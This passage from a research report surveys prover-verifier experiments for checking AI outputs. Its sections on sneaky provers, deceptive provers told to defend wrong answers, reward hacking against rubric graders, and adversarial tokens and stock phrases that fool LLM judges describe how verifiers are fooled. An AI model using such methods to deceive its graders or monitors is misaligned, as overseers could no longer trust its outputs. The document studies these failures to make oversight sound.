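Robust computations can tolerate some systematic errors, but the judge's errors and the prover's lies count toward the same limit. Suppose a computation with a fixed list of questions tolerates 10% wrong answers, and the judge is wrong on 4% of the questions. The verifier then has to catch any prover that lies on more than 6%, which raises the number of spot checks from 20 to 34 (derived here). If the judge is wrong on 10% or more of the questions, no number of spot checks is enough.

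### Proving that a hypothesis is close to the best

The proofs so far concern whether an answer is correct. In 2021, Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification, in which the prover offers a hypothesis (a rule that predicts labels) and claims only that the rule's error is close to the lowest that any rule in a given class can reach. This is the standard used in agnostic learning.

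Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, write opt for the lowest error in the class and require an error of at most

$$\alpha\cdot \text{opt}+\varepsilon$$

where α is at least 1. An honest prover must be able to lead the verifier to such a hypothesis with high probability. A dishonest prover, even with unlimited computing power, must not be able to get a much worse one accepted.

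The verifier alone can estimate a hypothesis's error from a modest number of random examples. It is harder to find out whether another rule in the class would do much better. Knowing that a hypothesis errs on 20% of examples doesn't tell the verifier whether opt, the lowest error of any rule in the class, is 19% or 5%. One approach is to estimate opt without finding the rule that achieves it. The prover then supplies a rule, and the verifier checks whether its error is close enough to that estimate.

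For some classes, this greatly reduces the data the verifier needs. Gur and colleagues study functions that depend on only k of their n input variables, with all inputs equally likely. With a prover's help, the verifier needs on the order of 2^k random examples, regardless of n. Their result for a class of shallow circuits is weaker because α grows with the number of inputs. Hammond and Adam-Day report that Mutreja and Shafer extended PAC verification from learning to more general statistical algorithms.

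A PAC proof could in principle certify how close a trained verifier is to the best one in its class. Developers need to know this to use the bound F + 2ε. No such proof exists yet for language-model verifiers, and one based on randomly sampled proofs would not cover the most convincing fake proof. The labels also define what counts as an error, so if a biased judge supplied them, the PAC proof would certify a verifier that comes close to reproducing the judge's bias.

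## What experiments with trained provers and verifiers measured

Without such a certificate, experimenters have to train a verifier, attack it and count its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind for checkability training. That experiment and most later ones measured something closer to an average error than to e_s, because few researchers have searched hard for the most convincing fake.

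### Training on grade-school mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family as both prover and verifier. The problems came from a grade-school math dataset with known answers, plus 100,000 more that ChatGPT generated. They split the problems in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same one. Each round started with fresh copies of both models. The verifier trained first, and the prover then trained against it by reinforcement learning.

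The reward that worked best breaks the theorem's conditions. The prover writes a batch of solutions for each problem, and each solution's convincingness score is compared with the batch average. A solution that scores above the average receives the difference as its reward if it fits the assigned role, and minus the difference if it doesn't. Every solution below the average receives −1. A solution that violates its role but scores 0.1 above the average therefore receives −0.1, which is more than the −1 given to a below-average solution that fits its role.

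A reward closer to the theorem gives each prover the verifier's score for solutions that fit its role and a low constant for all others. With this reward, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to fool the verifier in round 3 than in round 1, although training is meant to make the verifier harder to fool. The helpful and sneaky provers wrote in different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the styles instead of the errors. Such a verifier could have a low training loss and still accept an incorrect solution written in the helpful prover's style. With the other reward, which worked better, a very small classifier could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly in the first round but hardly better than chance in the last.

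Verifier size also mattered. Training went similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At one ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. At equal size, the prover became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. A tiny verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, and a sneaky prover may find it easier to predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. But Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of training solutions only for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, and acknowledge that poor settings could explain the failures at both extremes.

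### How long the attacks took

To test soundness, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers against the verifiers from five rounds. Two attacks used the rewards described above, and a third rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. The first two counted as successful once 95% of the sneaky prover's solutions were incorrect and those incorrect solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third counted as successful once the sneaky prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

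After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Two of the three attacks could still exploit a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4. Tuning cannot explain this difference, because Kirchner and colleagues had tuned for the smaller verifier.

These attackers were strong because each was as capable as the helpful prover and trained directly against the verifier. But the number of steps measures how long an attack takes, not e_s. A failed attack gives only a lower bound on e_s, and the true value can be far from zero (derived here). Suppose the scores are acceptance probabilities, the helpful prover's correct solutions score 0.9 on average, and the attacker's fake solutions score 1 on 40% of problems and 0 on the rest. The fakes average 0.4, so the attack counts as a failure, although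 e_s is at least 0.4.

The length of a training round has a similar limitation. Rounds in the main runs end only when the sneaky prover succeeds, so a longer round means that the prover needed more work to fool the verifier but still fooled it.

The experiments also measured how often the verifier's top-ranked solution among n was correct when half of the n were correct. This rate rose over the rounds. The incorrect solutions were the helpful prover's ordinary mistakes, so the result estimates how well the verifier ranks solutions when its opponent is no stronger than the most convincing of n/2 such mistakes.

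### Human checkers with 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that people can check, and they used small verifiers as a stand-in for people. In their main human study, 75 paid raters had 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded from the analysis four raters who did no better than chance.

Raters became less accurate and slower on solutions from a prover trained only for correctness. On the helpful prover's solutions they became more accurate and faster over the rounds, and by the end they matched their performance on the untrained prover's solutions, though the untrained prover solved far fewer problems. Each rater saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so their accuracy is one minus the average of the two error rates. Here too the incorrect solutions were honest mistakes, so the study did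 not test whether a prover could deceive people.

Kirchner and colleagues claim in their abstract that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge, but only a smaller pilot tested this. Ten raters had one minute each to judge the sneaky prover's solutions, and their accuracy fell over the rounds. However, they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue alone could have caused the decline. Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results.

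### A translator that keeps the solver's answer

Kim and Lee tested their decoupled game on a smaller scale. The solver and the translators started from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. They trained for two rounds on 16,000 grade-school problems and measured accuracy on 1,024 others.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained Llama model | 9.6% |
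| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of test problems, which alone explains why accuracy barely changed. A translator that copied the solver's text word for word would also score 57.0% without making anything easier to check (derived here). The table therefore shows that the game did not damage accuracy, but it provides no evidence about e_c or e_s.

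There is little evidence on checking. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing fakes in round 2 than in round 1, which suggests a more robust verifier, but Kim and Lee give no acceptance rates for correct or incorrect solutions. Instead of a human study, they offer sample solutions, which became shorter and more structured. They also note that their ordinary-game prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could explain part of its low score.

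### Deliberation between two models

The experiments in *Trust but Verify* involve no training. A prover model picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five separately checkable claims. In each of up to 12 rounds, a verifier model accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds weakest. If the verifier accepts the answer and the prover has never changed it, the system reports the answer as reliable.

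On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.4 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as verifier reported 43% of its answers, and 97.6% of those were correct. The reported answers were 34.8 percentage points more accurate than the unreported ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the smaller Haiku 4.5 as verifier reported 77% of its answers, and 84.2% of those were correct. When the verifier had to issue at least one challenge, Sonnet reported 65%, and 89.9% of those were correct. A simpler method, asking Sonnet each question eight times and reporting only unanimous answers, did better, with 91.5% correct on the 72% of questions it covered. It needed eight model calls per question, compared with about three for the basic exchange and six when a challenge was required.

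On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the accuracy gap between reported and other answers shrank or reversed for weaker pairs. On 513 of these questions, Sonnet's reported answers were 7.1 points less accurate than its others. With Opus 4.6 as prover and Sonnet as verifier, reported answers were only 4.3 points more accurate, while GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a gap of 27.9 points. *Trust but Verify*'s explanation is that Haiku lacked the knowledge to form useful challenges, so it questioned what it partly understood and accepted what it could not evaluate.

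That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because each pair changes both the prover and the verifier. On GPQA, giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a stronger verifier widened the gap from 6.6 to 17.3 points, but that run also allowed up to six attempts per question.

Precision alone does not show how often a verifier accepts wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues calculated that rate from the run records. The last column of the table was calculated for this report, and a verifier that ignores the proofs would score 1 in it.

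| Prover and verifier | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 14.9% | 66.9% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 4.4% | 54.2% | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Last Exam | 32.1% | 25.0% | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Last Exam | 36.9% | 73.5% | 0.63 |

These are average error rates against a prover that defends what it believes. Even without an attacker, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted more than a third of GPT-5.5's wrong answers. The uncertainty range for Haiku's reversed gap just includes zero. The data therefore show that its verdicts carried no useful information, but they don't establish that the verdicts were reliably backwards.

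Zhang and colleagues then told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on every GPQA question. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers, or 6.1%. When they also told Sonnet to stay convincing and that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18, or 9.1%. Both rates are lower than the 14.9% for honest mistakes, probably because honest mistakes are concentrated on hard questions, where Haiku is also weak. Since the deceptive prover had to answer the easy questions as well, its success rate is a closer analogue of e_s. It is still a lower bound, because the prover was instructed to deceive but not trained to.

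### Learned graders of mathematical proofs

Proofs are harder to grade than multiple-choice answers because a proof can fail at any line. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. People had planted errors in the solutions, each meant to lose a known number of points out of 7. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, models that saw only the problem and the solution agreed with expert grades at 0.53 at most, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.76.

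A reference solution and a marking scheme helped on average, but many models still graded too generously. Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few. Ospanov and colleagues set no pass mark, so these figures cannot be converted into a false-acceptance rate. But they show that several models lean towards accepting flawed proofs, even when the flaws come from a fixed set and nobody has optimized them against the grader.

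The samples of research-level proofs are small. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compares ordinary model graders with an agent that checks each step. The ordinary graders missed the planted flaws and rejected valid proofs over minor conventions. The agent caught all ten invalid proofs and passed eight of eleven valid ones. With only ten invalid proofs tested, the agent's true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence (derived here), even for flaws of the same kind.

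Other researchers measured precision. In *LemmaBench* (2026), human experts upheld 67% to 83% of the research-level proofs that a model judge had accepted. The system in *Theoria* (2026) certified 105 of 185 answers to questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam. Of those 105, 96 matched the reference answer on a strict reading, and all of them did on a favorable one.

Because precision depends on the prover's accuracy, these figures could correspond to very different false-acceptance rates. Suppose a judge has 75% precision and accepts 90% of correct proofs. It accepts 7.5% of incorrect proofs if the prover is right 20% of the time, but 45% if the prover is right 60% of the time (calculated for this report).

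Almost all judges make some of the same mistakes. One problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026) contains a false statement, which solvers "proved" by inventing algebraic facts. Nearly every leading judge scored these proofs 0.9 out of 1. On another flawed problem, Gemini 3 Pro took points off a solver for pointing out that the statement was false.

In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), most of the expert-labelled proofs were faulty, and the researchers warn that a verifier trained only on this set would reject too many correct proofs. They added correct examples by having models repair faulty proofs and stronger models check the repairs. This should lower the completeness error, but any faulty repair that the stronger models miss becomes a training example labelled "correct".

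### Graders under attack

The clearest lower bounds on e_s come from incorrect submissions built to fool a particular verifier. The table gives results collected in Gupta and Joshi's survey. Each row shows the share of cases in which the verifier accepted an incorrect submission.

| Verifier | Attack | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | A lone symbol or stock opening phrase | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | The same | 66.8% |
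| GPT-4o | The same | 14.6% |
| o1 | The same | 6.0% |
| Llama-based judges | Tokens added to a response | 27.5–58% |
| Qwen- and Gemma-based judges | The same | up to 23% |
| Unit tests for software fixes | One attempt per task | 18.4% |
| Unit tests for software fixes | Repeated attempts | 28.5% |

The unit tests give the most direct estimate of e_s because the attacker looked for a wrong solution to each task separately, though the tests are not a learned verifier. The single-attempt attack missed more than a third of the weak tasks that the repeated attack found. Its gap d, defined earlier, was at least 0.10.

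The same kinds of verifier can have quite different error rates when they are not under attack. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of ordinary incorrect solutions to a standard set of math problems. They also cite a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Both false-acceptance rates are average errors, not estimates of e_s.

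Training a prover against a verifier is a stronger test than a fixed attack. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini checked medical answers against a list of criteria while the prover trained on its verdicts, and a panel of stronger models judged the same answers. Early in training, the panel rejected about 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited, and this share rose by about 25 points for all three prover sizes. Gupta and Joshi measured a false-positive rate of 10.3% for the weak medical judge on its original test. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of credited criteria and the second a share of unmet ones, but the rise during training shows that the prover moved towards answers the judge gets wrong. A prover trained against the stronger GPT-OSS-120B kept improving until the end of training.

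Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates come from tests on fixed outputs, and that nobody had directly measured how far such tests understate a verifier's errors during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) makes this measurement possible by training a 4-billion-parameter prover against seven deliberately weakened verifiers on a task whose rules a program can check exactly. The program scores every attempt, which gives the false-acceptance rate against the trained prover at each step. Because the method requires a perfect verifier, it works only on tasks where the weakened verifiers are unnecessary.

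### What an attack can miss

Different attacks find different weaknesses. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a simpler deceptive prover succeeded on 12 questions and a more elaborate one on 18. The published significance test (p = 0.307) implies that they both succeeded on only three questions (derived here), so the more elaborate prover failed on nine questions where the simpler one succeeded. Together they succeeded on 27 of 198 questions, or 13.6%, which is a lower bound on e_s if Haiku always gives the same verdict on the same defense. If the two provers had found weak questions independently, an overlap of three would suggest about 12 × 18 / 3 = 72 weak questions, or 36%. That overlap is too small for a reliable estimate, but the true share could be far above the more elaborate prover's 9.1% success rate.

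Training judges against known attacks leaves them vulnerable to others. Gupta and Joshi report that retraining judges on the tokens that had fooled them cut the average number of false acceptances during prover training from 655 to 42. A new search then found other tokens that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Testing only the old tokens would have badly underestimated e_s.

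A trained attacker may also miss fakes that differ from problem to problem. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) used a verifier that accepts the correct answer plus certain wrong ones, and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the false-positive rate fixed. Provers exploited the verifier more when more problems shared an accepted wrong answer. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model, which suggests that a shortcut learned on one problem spreads to others through the shared weights. But if every problem has an accepted wrong answer, e_s is 1 whether or not those answers are the same (derived here). A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of soundness when each problem would need its own fake.

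An upper bound on e_s has to come from the structure of the check. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that must satisfy J requirements. If an organizer checks one at random in each round, a faulty schedule passes a round with probability at most 1 − 1/J, whatever the prover says. If the organizer carries out each check correctly with probability at least 0.9, the bound becomes 1 − 0.9/J. With 100 requirements, the organizer must require 332 passed checks to push the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5% (derived here). A correct schedule's guaranteed chance of passing that many checks is 0.9³³², which is practically zero.

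The method works better when each check catches a large share of errors. A simple random test of the product of two matrices exposes a wrong result at least half the time. With five such tests, and assuming a person is about 99% reliable on each test, Zhang and colleagues show that a wrong product is accepted at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. These bounds hold against every prover, as long as no prover can present its answer in a way that makes the person's check less reliable.
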